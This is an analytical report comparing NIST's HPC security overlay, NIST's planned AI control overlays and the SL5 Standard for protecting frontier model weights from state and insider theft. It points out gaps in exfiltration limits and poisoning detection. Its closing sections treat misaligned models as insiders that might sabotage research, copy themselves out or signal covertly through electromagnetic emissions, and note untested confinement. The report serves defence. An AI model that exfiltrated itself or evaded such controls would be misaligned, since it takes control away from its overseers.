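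| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Scan systems for vulnerabilities | Reinterpreted: scanning one node may be enough for a group of identical ones | Repeated scans slow the system |
| CM-7(1), Periodic Review | Review unnecessary functions at an interval the organisation sets | Tightened: at least once a year, and perhaps quarterly in the access and management zones | Those two zones are sensitive and change often |
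| AC-10, Concurrent Session Control | None at moderate impact | Added, but with a higher limit than an office system would have | HPC systems support many interactive jobs |

For encryption during transmission, SC-8(1), the draft accepts unencrypted traffic inside the system if other measures, such as a private network, compensate.

Relaxing CM-7(5) suits AI researchers, who change their scripts often, but it would also allow a script that copies the weights. The draft's discussion of CM-7 recommends isolating users to limit the damage from harmful software. However, isolation offers little protection if the malicious script belongs to someone who is allowed to read the weights.

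### What it lacks for weight protection

**Threat model.** The draft overlay does not name the attackers that a system should withstand. It uses the moderate baseline so that it suits many kinds of HPC system, and operators with greater needs are expected to customise it. SP 800-223 covers malicious insiders and supply-chain attacks, but it also gives much attention to problems of shared research machines, such as buggy user software, accidental deletion and leaks between projects.

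A developer of frontier models would need a stricter starting point. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends building an AI overlay on a proven baseline such as NIST's high one. The paper considers data centres that a single owner uses to train frontier models, and assumes attacks by capable states and sophisticated insiders.

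An operator could attach most of SP 800-234's guidance to the high baseline, but would have to review each relaxation first. For example, the draft's advice on backups, in its discussion of CP-1 (the contingency planning policy), describes intermediate results as having "little innate value". This may be true of a weather simulation, but in AI training an intermediate result can be a checkpoint. The Foundation for American Innovation describes checkpoints as portable copies of the model and recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

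The same discussion suggests training users to copy their results promptly to external archives. For an AI developer, that could mean sending the weights outside the cluster's protection. But the draft's discussion of CP-9, System Backup, accepts that operators cannot back up everything, so there could be fewer copies of the weights to steal.

The draft's only guidance specific to accelerators is to clear their memory between users. It gives no advice on recording who reads that memory or on protecting the accelerators' firmware, the built-in software that controls them.

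Guo and Tomlinson go much further in SP 800-239, warning that attackers could tamper with accelerator firmware or exploit the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. The controller works independently of the server's operating system, so security software running on the operating system might miss an attack. The think tank adds that the links between accelerators lack the inspection points that existing standards assume.

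The draft leaves SC-7, Boundary Protection, and its moderate-baseline enhancements unchanged, including SC-7(5), which requires a system to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. The draft does not add SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, and it sets no limit on how much data may leave the system.

The overlay's guidance on AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement, shows how much it prioritizes speed. AC-4 requires a system to enforce rules on where information may flow. In the draft, Guo and colleagues route outside users' connections through the access zone, but where inspection slows a large transfer, they let operators inspect a copy while the original continues unimpeded. This can detect a theft but may not stop it in time, because a terabyte of weights would take only 80 seconds to transfer at 100 gigabits per second.

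SP 800-239 mentions a more direct defence, which is to limit the speed of traffic through the gateways of some high-security AI data centres. This resembles the measure RAND calls for at SL4, but Guo and Tomlinson mention it only as an option and give no figure for the limit.

SP 800-239 also lists model theft and state-sponsored attackers among its threats, but it is a preparatory analysis for later guidelines, not an overlay. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related initiative. Comments on it closed on 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but a final version could be written into federal contracts.

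## NIST's overlays for AI systems

SP 800-234 applies to one type of machine, regardless of what its users run on it. NIST is also drafting overlays for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and for companies that develop AI models. NIST began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October 2026.

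### From concept paper to new name

The project grew out of NIST's work on the Cyber AI Profile, a planned guide to AI's security risks and its uses in defense. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a bulletin to people who follow that work, workshop feedback led the agency to plan more practical guidelines based on its existing resources. In *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) report that participants raised ideas for specific, risk-based guidance and use cases.

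On 14 August 2025, NIST released a concept paper proposing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers (NIST, 2025). *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) gives as a reason for the project that existing AI security guidelines are often very general, and organisations need ones that assessors can apply consistently.

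In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the first overlay, with eleven sample entries. It sought feedback at a workshop and set a deadline of 13 February for written comments. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list a session on the overlays.

NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because of an executive order of 29 September, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The order directs federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

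The list of use cases did not change with the name, so the project still covers more than the most capable models, including tools that sort job applications. NIST left its earlier documents unchanged, and the outline keeps the old name.

### The planned volumes

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of Interagency Reports (IRs), in this order:

| Volume | Subject | Planned public draft |
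|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | April to June 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data | April to June 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI, which creates text, images and other content | Later in 2026 or 2027 |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Later in 2026 or 2027 |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, which act with limited human supervision, alone or in groups | Later in 2026 or 2027 |

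NIST intends to finalise all five overlays in 2027 if it has the resources. It also plans to release them in machine-readable formats.

NIST originally aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. The project page, as updated on 20 October, still lists no public draft, only the outline. The outline is therefore the best evidence of what the overlays will contain, though NIST may change it.

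Pillitteri and Vassilev listed generative AI as the first use case in 2025, but the outline makes predictive AI the first volume. The predictive AI overlay covers two business tasks, analysing sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and scanning résumés to predict which candidates will succeed. For both tasks, it covers models that the organisation runs itself and models that a cloud provider hosts.

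### From attacks to controls

NIST builds the overlays from a list of known attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), numbered NIST AI 100-2, classifies these attacks and the defences against them. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.031.

In the outline's method, NIST first maps the attacks and defences to SP 800-53 controls, then identifies the controls an organisation should already have from the moderate baseline, and finally tailors controls to the use case.

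Pillitteri and Vassilev give the example of model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model so that it behaves wrongly, performs worse or contains a hidden backdoor. They name eleven controls that might help, including AC-6 (Least Privilege), SC-32 (System Partitioning), SI-7(1) (Integrity Checks) and SR-3 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes). The moderate baseline already includes all of them except SC-32, which requires an organisation to split a system into parts and keep them in separate physical or logical environments.

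Of the controls NIST lists against model poisoning, only SC-32 (system partitioning) is not already in the moderate baseline. But an organisation may have applied a baseline control such as AC-6 (least privilege) to its staff accounts and never to its training software. Pillitteri and Vassilev therefore include a gap analysis, in which the organisation checks whether its existing controls address the risks specific to AI.

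If *C* is the set of controls that the attacks call for and *M* is the moderate baseline, the overlay has two parts:

*new requirements = C without M*

*existing requirements with AI guidance = controls in both C and M*

Of the outline's eleven sample entries, six are new requirements and five give AI guidance on controls from the moderate baseline.

This split depends on what NIST puts in *M*. The outline assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline and has a wider security programme. NIST asked for comments on the baseline assumption and encouraged other ways to identify the controls an organisation already has. It said it would revisit the assumption after the workshop and written feedback.

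### Two sample entries

Each entry in the outline has the same fields, and the entries for AC-6 and SC-7(10) fill them in as follows:

| Field | AC-6, Least Privilege | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | No |
| Phases of the AI life cycle | Continuous | Model deployment and model maintenance |
| Assumptions | Access control for AI may be part of the organisation's wider system for managing identities | Exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it |
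| Tailoring | Discussion only | Discussion only |
| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and .013 | NISTAML.03 and .031 to .034 |

The catalogue's AC-6 requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. The outline extends the discussion to "non-human identities", such as services and AI agents. It suggests that organisations consider giving training pipelines, inference services (which run the finished model) and monitoring agents "unique, non-shared identities". It also suggests restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

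Suppose a company's training pipeline and its testing service share an account that can read and write everything. An attacker who takes over the testing service can alter the training data or copy any checkpoint. With separate identities, the testing service could read only the model under test. NIST wrote this advice for predictive AI, but it is also useful for weight storage.

The outline applies SC-7(10) to information that leaks from a deployed model "as a function of application usage". For example, an attacker might send thousands of slightly different résumés to a hiring model, record the scores and use them to train a copy. The attacker could do this without stealing a file, and each request would look like ordinary traffic.

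According to the added discussion, exfiltration tests can check for places where an attacker could feed data into the model to extract more of its training data. How often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is. But the outline leaves the interval parameter open, as do FedRAMP and CNSSI 1253.

The text of SC-7(10) covers theft by an administrator who copies a weight file. NIST's discussion of the enhancement, however, deals with information leaking through a model's inputs and outputs, so it is of little help against that theft. The SL5 Standard adapts SC-7(10) to stored weights.

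NIST's assumption that ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration during training is also a poor fit for frontier models. It is more plausible for a small hiring model than for weights that a foreign intelligence service wants. A developer's newest model is still secret during training, and a checkpoint from near the end of the run may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

### What an assessor can check

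The outline's format lets NIST change a control's requirement, parameters or discussion. None of the eleven sample entries rewords a requirement. Ten change only the discussion, and the eleventh, RA-5, also sets a parameter. A discussion explains a requirement without adding to it, so an assessor has less to test than the length of the entries suggests.

| Sample entries | What an assessor can test beyond the moderate baseline |
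|---|---|
| AC-6, CM-2, CM-4, SI-4(2) | Nothing new, because the organisation already has to meet these controls |
| RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Whether the organisation scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals it sets |
| SA-11(2), SA-15(1), SA-15(8), SC-5(3), SC-7(10), SI-3(8) | Whether the organisation meets the enhancement as the catalogue words it |

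The six enhancements add requirements for an organisation that has only the moderate baseline. For example, the overlay selects SC-7(10), so the organisation must do something to prevent exfiltration. But it could ignore NIST's advice on extraction through queries and still argue that it complies.

The shared account in the AC-6 example leads to a similar dispute. An assessor could argue that the testing service has more access than it needs, which would violate AC-6 itself. The overlay's discussion would support that argument, but it only calls for organisations to consider separate identities. The company could reply that it considered and rejected them, so two assessors might reach different conclusions.

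Even in the parameter for RA-5, NIST does not define a significant change to a model, and the organisation still chooses the regular interval between scans. One company might scan after every fine-tuning run, and another only when it replaces the model.

Some of the discussions read like requirements. For SA-15(1), Quality Metrics, the outline says that organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails to meet their own metrics. If NIST wants assessors to enforce this, putting it in the control's requirement would be clearer.

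Pillitteri and Vassilev note that the overlays can reuse NIST's existing assessment guidelines, SP 800-53A, so assessors don't need to learn a new method. However, those guidelines are for testing the catalogue's requirements, so they are unlikely to make assessments of AI systems more consistent where the overlay changes only a control's discussion.

NIST can revise advice in a discussion more easily than a requirement as attacks change, and organisations can adapt it to different systems. This flexibility is useful because the series has to cover both a small model on a company's own server and a large one that a cloud provider hosts. But for a weight store that must withstand attacks by capable states, a developer would want some of the advice written as requirements that an outside assessor could check.

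### The volume for AI developers

IR 8605C is the planned volume closest to the needs of a company that trains frontier models. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would map SP 800-53 controls to two other NIST documents if resources allow. These are AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful AI models, and SP 800-218A, which deals directly with model weights.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. It divides each practice into tasks and adds recommendations (things an organisation should do) and considerations (things it should consider doing). The general framework had no task specifically for model weights, so SP 800-218A adds one, PS.1.3, and gives it high priority.

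PS.1.3 tells organisations to protect weights from unauthorised access and modification by keeping them separate from training data, minimising access to them and monitoring them continuously. PS.1.1, a related task on code storage, recommends that people have only indirect access to weights and suggests considering a ban on all human access. Indirect access resembles RAND's idea of an interface that answers queries but resists copying.

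NIST has not published the mapping from these practices to SP 800-53. The controls in the table are therefore inferred from their subject matter:

| Practice for weights in SP 800-218A | Task | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only indirect access | PS.1.1 | AC-6, with added guidance |
| Consider preventing all human access | PS.1.1 | AC-3, Access Enforcement, with added guidance |
| Keep weights separate from training data | PS.1.3 | SC-32, System Partitioning |
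| Monitor confidentiality and integrity continuously | PS.1.3 | SI-4, System Monitoring, and SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity |
| Encrypt weights | PS.1.3 | SC-28(1), Cryptographic Protection |
| Require several people to authorise an action | PS.1.3 | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization |
| Use air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks | PS.1.3 | SC-7, Boundary Protection, with added guidance |

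Only SC-32 and AC-3(2) would be new to an organisation with the moderate baseline. The other controls would need guidance or parameter values to reach the strength that Booth and colleagues describe. For example, SC-7 requires an organisation to manage its connections to outside networks, whereas an air gap removes them.

An overlay could also make some of these practices more binding. Booth and colleagues offer encryption, approval by several people and air gaps as examples of measures an organisation might choose in proportion to its risk. A developer that judged encryption sufficient could follow the recommendation without requiring a second person's approval. If IR 8605C selected AC-3(2), which requires approval by two people, the developer would have to implement it or record a reason for leaving it out.

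SP 800-218A covers model development, including training and fine-tuning, but not deployment or operation. The sample entry for SC-7(10) covers deployment but focuses on leaks through a model's use. Neither may therefore cover the theft of a weight file from a cluster that serves customers. IR 8605C would need to extend the development practices to those clusters, because a deployed model's weights are just as useful to a thief.

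### The fit for frontier weights

NIST chose this scope because it views AI as a kind of software. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any other software. In the concept paper, which MeriTalk quotes, NIST accepts that AI brings different security challenges but says that AI security depends closely on the underlying IT infrastructure. Many organisations already use SP 800-53 on that infrastructure, so an overlay lets them add AI to their existing processes.

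OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* quotes Victoria Pillitteri, a supervisory computer scientist at NIST, as telling a workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra". The overlays are meant to give guidance on the extra part.

This view suits weight theft in one respect, because copying a file is an ordinary IT risk. But for the same reason, NIST's method may leave much of the protection of weights to the baseline. The method starts from attacks on machine learning, so it has no obvious place for the bribery and other insider methods on RAND's list. To stop those, an organisation must rely on its other controls, which in the outline are the moderate baseline and its general security programme.

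A moderate rating may be reasonable for a model that predicts when a pump will fail. A frontier developer would probably rate the confidentiality of its weights as high, which would make the whole system high-impact.

The developer could use the overlay with the high baseline instead of the moderate one. It would still have to add all six enhancements from the samples, because the high baseline doesn't include them either. It would also lack guidance from the overlay on controls that NIST selects only for high-impact systems, such as SC-7(21), Isolation of System Components.

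Besides the eleven samples, the outline lists 48 controls and enhancements that NIST might include in the predictive AI overlay. Several could help protect weights, such as SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest), SC-32 and SI-23 (Information Fragmentation). SI-23 requires an organisation to split information across several systems, so that a thief who breaks into one gets only part of the information. Neither SC-7(21) nor AC-3(2) is on the list. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks. RAND's limit on how fast data can leave a weight store would be a good candidate.

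The early focus on predictive AI also affects which risks the samples cover. A job applicant who manipulates a résumé is a realistic attacker for a hiring tool, and the list includes several privacy controls because résumés contain personal information. If a cloud provider hosts the model, the employer may never hold the weights at all. Later volumes could address frontier weights more directly, and NIST names model weights among the components the series will cover. In a post for NIST, Pillitteri also raises the possibility of further use cases for organisations that develop AI.

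The overlays will be voluntary. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. A developer could therefore adopt the guidance on least privilege, leave out SC-7(10) and still say it used the overlay. A customer or insurer would have to ask which entries the developer had implemented.

NIST may be leaving the strongest protection to its separate work on AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239 responds to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson intend to use the HPC overlay and its underlying threat analysis to develop the later guidelines, but they have not chosen a baseline for them. The HPC overlay, like the AI outline, starts from the moderate baseline.

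## The SL5 Standard as an overlay

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) adapts SP 800-53 for developers of models that might be top-priority targets for theft by the most capable states. Unlike NIST's overlays for supercomputers and AI systems, it starts with the users who have the greatest security needs.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Standard was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. The task force is part of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, according to the task force's page on IST's website, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre providers. A separate executive track gives strategic direction. The IST page gives a total of about 50 people for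 the whole group, which may be an older figure.

The standard's contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Joyce also signed the 2022 edition of CNSSI 1253 for CNSS. That instruction is one of the layers of Impact Level 6 (IL6). Thiergart and colleagues note that a contributor does not necessarily endorse everything in the standard.

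Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft with 43 controls and enhancements from 10 control families. The Task Force has no power to impose it, so developers would adopt it voluntarily.

### The attacker and the assets

The standard assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 security "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

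They list four kinds of asset to protect:

- covered models, which are models that the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection
- research and software that could help a rival build similar models
- inputs, which an attacker could use to corrupt a model
- outputs, which an attacker could use to copy or reverse-engineer one.

The standard covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all four. This is broader than the scope of RAND's levels.

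A primary use case for the SL5 Standard is a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model for internal research than from selling access to it. This explains why the SL5 Network, on which the developer trains and uses covered models, has no external connections. A company could accept this isolation for an internal research model, but it could not serve customers over the internet from the same network.

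### Why the standard covers so little

Version 0.1 covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing the organisation's capabilities, because the Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. For example, a chip's security features have to be in its design before manufacturing starts.

The limit explains why half of the catalogue's 20 families are missing, including audit and accountability (AU), incident response (IR) and media protection (MP). A developer can change many logging settings in a day, so rules for them can wait. But PS-6 (Access Agreements) is included even though it has no obvious long lead time. It mainly requires staff to sign documents such as non-disclosure agreements, which a legal department could probably draft in weeks.

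### Three reasons for choosing an overlay

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing the standard as an overlay.

The first is that SP 800-53 is a proven framework and the standard choice for high-security organisations. This is a good reason to reuse its controls, but it is little evidence about the new guidance. Organisations have used boundary protection for decades, whereas some of the accelerator features the standard requires do not yet exist in commercial products. SP 800-53 also has no direct equivalent for the standard's rules on constructing secure buildings, so those are in a separate section outside the overlay.

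Second, organisations that already implement NIST's controls can adopt an overlay more easily. A developer that runs systems for the government may already have the necessary policies, records and assessors. A developer that has never used SP 800-53 benefits much less, because it has to learn the catalogue as well as the overlay.

The third is that an overlay shows only the differences from existing baselines. However, the SL5 entries show what the standard adds to the catalogue's wording of a control, but not whether the control is already in NIST's high baseline or in IL6. Readers have to check that separately.

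### How an entry works

An entry can have four parts. Two come word for word from NIST: the control text and the discussion. The Task Force adds the other two, which are parameter values and supplemental guidance. Here is AC-4(9), Human Reviews, in summary:

| Part | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Control text | NIST | Enforce human review of the information flows that the organisation chooses, under conditions that it chooses |
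| Discussion | NIST | Human review can supplement or replace automatic filters when a fully automatic decision is not possible |
| Parameter values | Task Force | Flows: data that automated detection has quarantined. Conditions: the detector flags the data as potentially malicious, hits an error or finds the case ambiguous |
| Supplemental guidance | Task Force | People decide whether to clear or reject the data. They may review all of it or a large enough sample to check the detector, and they look more closely at riskier data |

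Entries in the SL5 Standard are longer because they include NIST's text, but a reader can follow them without opening SP 800-53. NIST's overlay for high-performance computing includes only the changes.

AC-4(9) works together with two other entries. Under the policy that the Task Force sets for AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement, all external data must wait in a staging area, and only data that passes screening may move to internal systems. AC-4(15), Detection of Unsanctioned Information, requires an organisation to look for content that it has banned. The Task Force defines the banned content as adversarial content, such as training data that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor in a model.

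When a developer downloads a large set of public code for training, the code first goes to the staging area, which is physically separate from internal systems, and a detector scans it. If the detector flags 200 files, those files stay in quarantine and people review some or all of them. The other files can move to the SL5 Network. The Task Force created this screening process for AI data by setting a few parameter values in general controls on information flow.

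This process has two weaknesses. First, Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so they call for investment in research. Second, their summary of the architecture says data stays in staging until it completes both automated detection and human review, but AC-4 lets data through once automated screening validates it. Under AC-4 as written, a poisoned file that the detector misses may never reach a human reviewer.

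### Sorting the 43 controls

The table sorts the 43 entries by whether NIST's high baseline includes them.

| Family | In NIST's high baseline | Not in NIST's high baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Access Control | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization; AC-4(9), Human Reviews; AC-4(15), Detection of Unsanctioned Information |
| Configuration Management | CM-7(5), Authorized Software | None |
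| Identification and Authentication | IA-3, Device Identification and Authentication | None |
| Physical and Environmental Protection | None | PE-2(3), Restrict Unescorted Access; PE-3(8), Access Control Vestibules; PE-19(1), National Emissions Policies and Procedures |
| Program Management | None | PM-12, Insider Threat Program |
| Personnel Security | PS-2, Position Risk Designation; PS-3, Personnel Screening; PS-6, Access Agreements | None |
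| System and Services Acquisition | SA-4, Acquisition Process; SA-11, Developer Testing and Evaluation; SA-17, Developer Security and Privacy Architecture and Design; SA-21, Developer Screening | SA-20, Customized Development of Critical Components |
| Supply Chain Risk Management | SR-6, Supplier Assessments and Reviews; SR-9, Tamper Resistance and Detection; SR-9(1), Multiple Stages of System Development Life Cycle; SR-10, Inspection of Systems or Components; SR-11, Component Authenticity | SR-3(1), Diverse Supply Base; SR-3(3), Sub-tier Flow Down; SR-5(2), Assessments Prior to Selection, Acceptance, Modification, or Update; SR-13, Supplier Inventory |
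| System and Communications Protection | SC-7, Boundary Protection; SC-7(21), Isolation of System Components; SC-8(1), Cryptographic Protection; SC-13, Cryptographic Protection | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration; SC-8(5), Protected Distribution System; SC-15(3), Disabling and Removal in Secure Work Areas; SC-28(3), Cryptographic Keys; SC-29, Heterogeneity; SC-32, System Partitioning; SC-49, Hardware-enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement |
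| System and Information Integrity | SI-3, Malicious Code Protection; SI-7(15), Code Authentication | SI-3(10), Malicious Code Analysis; SI-7(9), Verify Boot Process; SI-7(10), Protection of Boot Firmware |
| **Total** | **21** | **22** |

PM-12 and SR-13 are special cases. NIST applies program management controls, such as PM-12, to a whole organisation and leaves them out of its impact baselines. SR-13 comes from SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk, not from SP 800-53.

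IL6 already includes some of the 22 entries in the right-hand column, but their status is less certain:

| Status in IL6 | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Included | AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SI-7(9) | 3 |
| Not selected by CNSS, though another layer of IL6 may add them | AC-4(9), AC-4(15), PE-2(3), PE-3(8) | 4 |
| Unconfirmed | PE-19(1), PM-12, SA-20, SC-8(5), SC-15(3), SC-28(3), SC-29, SC-32, SC-49, SI-3(10), SI-7(10), SR-3(1), SR-3(3), SR-5(2) | 14 |
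| In neither IL6 nor the high baseline | SR-13 | 1 |

The entry for SI-7(9) is inferred from a remark by Thiergart and colleagues that CNSSI 1253 requires boot checks on all components that support them. The four entries in the second row could still be in IL6, since IL6 includes AC-3(2) even though CNSS does not select it.

For a developer that starts from NIST's high baseline, 22 of the 43 entries add controls. The other 21 change only the parameters or guidance of controls that the developer already has.

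Assuming that IL6 keeps all 21 entries from the high baseline, a developer at IL6 could have anywhere from 1 (2%) to 19 (44%) new selections. Even with 19, most of the difference would be in parameters and guidance.

All 43 entries in the SL5 Standard have supplemental guidance, and 19 of them (44%) also set at least one parameter. In NIST's outline for its AI overlays, only one of the eleven sample entries sets a parameter. The SL5 Standard therefore gives an assessor more fixed values to check, though some add little. For SC-8(1), for example, the Task Force requires encryption to both prevent disclosure and detect changes, which CNSS already requires.

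The other 24 entries add only guidance. Seven of them have no blanks, and the remaining 17 leave all of theirs for the developer to fill. SC-7(10) is one of the 17, so the SL5 Standard, like FedRAMP, CNSSI 1253 and NIST's AI outline, does not specify how often a developer must test for exfiltration.

### Whether the guidance is binding

Much of what the overlay adds is in guidance, so it matters whether that guidance is binding. NIST's discussions explain a control without adding requirements, but the Task Force's guidance often reads like a set of rules. For example, its guidance for CM-7(5) adds a ban, absent from NIST's text, on interactive coding environments inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the SL5 Network that hold the systems with direct access to covered models.

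If a researcher opens an interactive notebook next to the weights, using software on the approved list, an assessor who treats SL5 guidance as a requirement would record a failure. An assessor who treats it as NIST treats a control's discussion section could pass the developer. Thiergart and colleagues describe the guidance as tailoring that does not replace the base requirements, but that does not settle whether the guidance is binding.

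The Task Force could settle this by moving its firmest rules into control extensions, the format CNSS uses to change a control formally, and reserving the guidance for advice.

Ten of the supply chain and acquisition entries are also harder to assess because their guidance is mainly an instruction to developers to apply SP 800-161, with a sentence or two on what to emphasise. An assessor would have to decide which parts of that much longer document apply.

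### The missing baseline

The main weakness of version 0.1 is that it is an overlay without a finished baseline. Thiergart and colleagues call it a partial overlay and say that SL5 also needs "most controls from existing high-security baselines". They plan to build the complete overlay on IL6, but leave the mapping to later revisions.

"Most" of IL6's 611 controls and enhancements could mean anywhere from 306 to 610 of them. A developer that implemented all 43 entries perfectly still could not claim to have reached SL5, and it would have no list of what else it needed to implement.

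The guidance also relies on controls that the standard does not include: AC-2(13), IR-4, RA-3, SC-12 and SI-4. AC-2(13), for example, requires an organisation to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk. The Task Force's guidance on insider threats refers to this control for suspending access but sets no deadline. A developer that also followed CNSSI 1253 would have to disable the account within 30 minutes, while one that followed only the SL5 Standard could choose its own deadline.

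The mapping will also have to settle how SL5's parameter values combine with existing ones. IA-3 requires an organisation to specify which devices it will authenticate before they connect. The Task Force specifies "AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves". For a developer that already authenticates every server and laptop, this value could add to the existing list or replace it. Under the draft catalogue's rule for IL6, where the last layer takes precedence, it would replace the broader list, and the overlay would weaken the control.

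SI-7(15), Code Authentication, has the same problem, because its parameter value also covers only accelerators. The SL5 Standard avoids this in SI-7(9), which deals with checking that a system starts up with authorised software. There it sets rules for accelerators and leaves other components to the applicable frameworks. A similar sentence about other components in IA-3 and SI-7(15) would prevent the narrower reading.

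Another problem is that the standard's reference list cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253 instead of the current 2022 edition. NIST added the supply chain family (SR) to its catalogue in Revision 5, published in 2020, so the 2014 edition cannot include it. Nine of the 43 entries come from that family, and a mapping based on the 2014 edition would make all nine look new. The Task Force should use the 2022 edition.

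### The earlier draft catalogue

The Task Force's earlier work had a clearer starting point in IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, online by December 2025, changes IL6's selection of controls and adds some new ones. It has a baseline version of SL5 and optional overlays for developers that make further security assumptions.

| | Draft catalogue | Version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | IL6 | None yet; IL6 planned |
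| Intended scope | A full selection of controls | 43 entries with long lead times |
| Controls from outside SP 800-53 | Planned | SR-13, plus a separate section on buildings |
| Optional overlays | "AI as Insider Threat", "Distrust Construction Firms" and two unnamed placeholders | None |

The options would let developers with different concerns share one baseline. For example, a company that did not fully trust the contractor that built its data centre could select "Distrust Construction Firms". But every option creates another version of SL5, so a customer would need to know which options each developer had chosen before comparing developers.

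The draft's approach is better for an assessor, who needs a complete list. Version 0.1 is more useful to a developer that is choosing a site or negotiating with a chip maker now, because it picks out the decisions that cannot wait. The Task Force could still publish the full selection later without changing the urgent entries.

Version 0.1 also lacks the first of the draft's options. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models, whose goals conflict with their developer's, as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. They include no measures specific to this threat in this version, but expect later revisions to address it more directly.

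The SL5 Standard argues that defences against states largely overlap with defences against misaligned models, and this is partly true. For example, a network without external connections blocks both spies and models. In one passage, it treats the model as an attacker and warns that an advanced AI could use a machine's electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly.

The overlap is weaker for controls on people, because background checks and access agreements do nothing about a model. The standard also allows covered models to write and run research experiments without full human review if the code runs in a confined environment outside the Weight Enclaves. This speeds up research but gives a misaligned model regular opportunities to run its own code. The confinement has to hold every time, but version 0.1 has no separate control for testing it against the model.

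### Cost, dilution and the option to reach SL5

SL5 would be expensive. A developer would need shielded buildings, specialised chips and a staff-vetting programme, and would have to do its most valuable research on a network with no outside connections. The standard's limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave may also make training across several sites infeasible. A developer that adopted SL5 could fall behind rivals that did not.

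The SL5 Task Force says that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive would take unprecedented coordination between companies and governments. It says developers need not operate at SL5 now. Its mission is to give them the option of reaching SL5 in the coming years and of activating it within six months of deciding to, though IST's page gives three to six months.

This only partly answers the objection about cost. A developer that waits can avoid the slower research and stricter working conditions until it activates SL5. But it has to pay in advance for the buildings and hardware, which are the measures that version 0.1 covers. The option is less burdensome than full SL5 but may still be expensive, and the standard doesn't estimate the expense.

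Another objection is that developers will weaken SL5 until it is affordable. The standard allows this in several ways. Each developer decides which models are covered, so it could set the threshold just above its best model. It also sets its own bandwidth limits, and its own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question and are considering a reduced specification for shielded racks.

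Some flexibility is reasonable in a first draft, since a rule that no developer could follow would protect nothing. The Task Force says it wants to adapt existing measures to the AI industry's practical needs, which could mean finding cheaper ways to get the same protection. But without a complete list of requirements, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a cheaper measure protects as well as the one it replaces.

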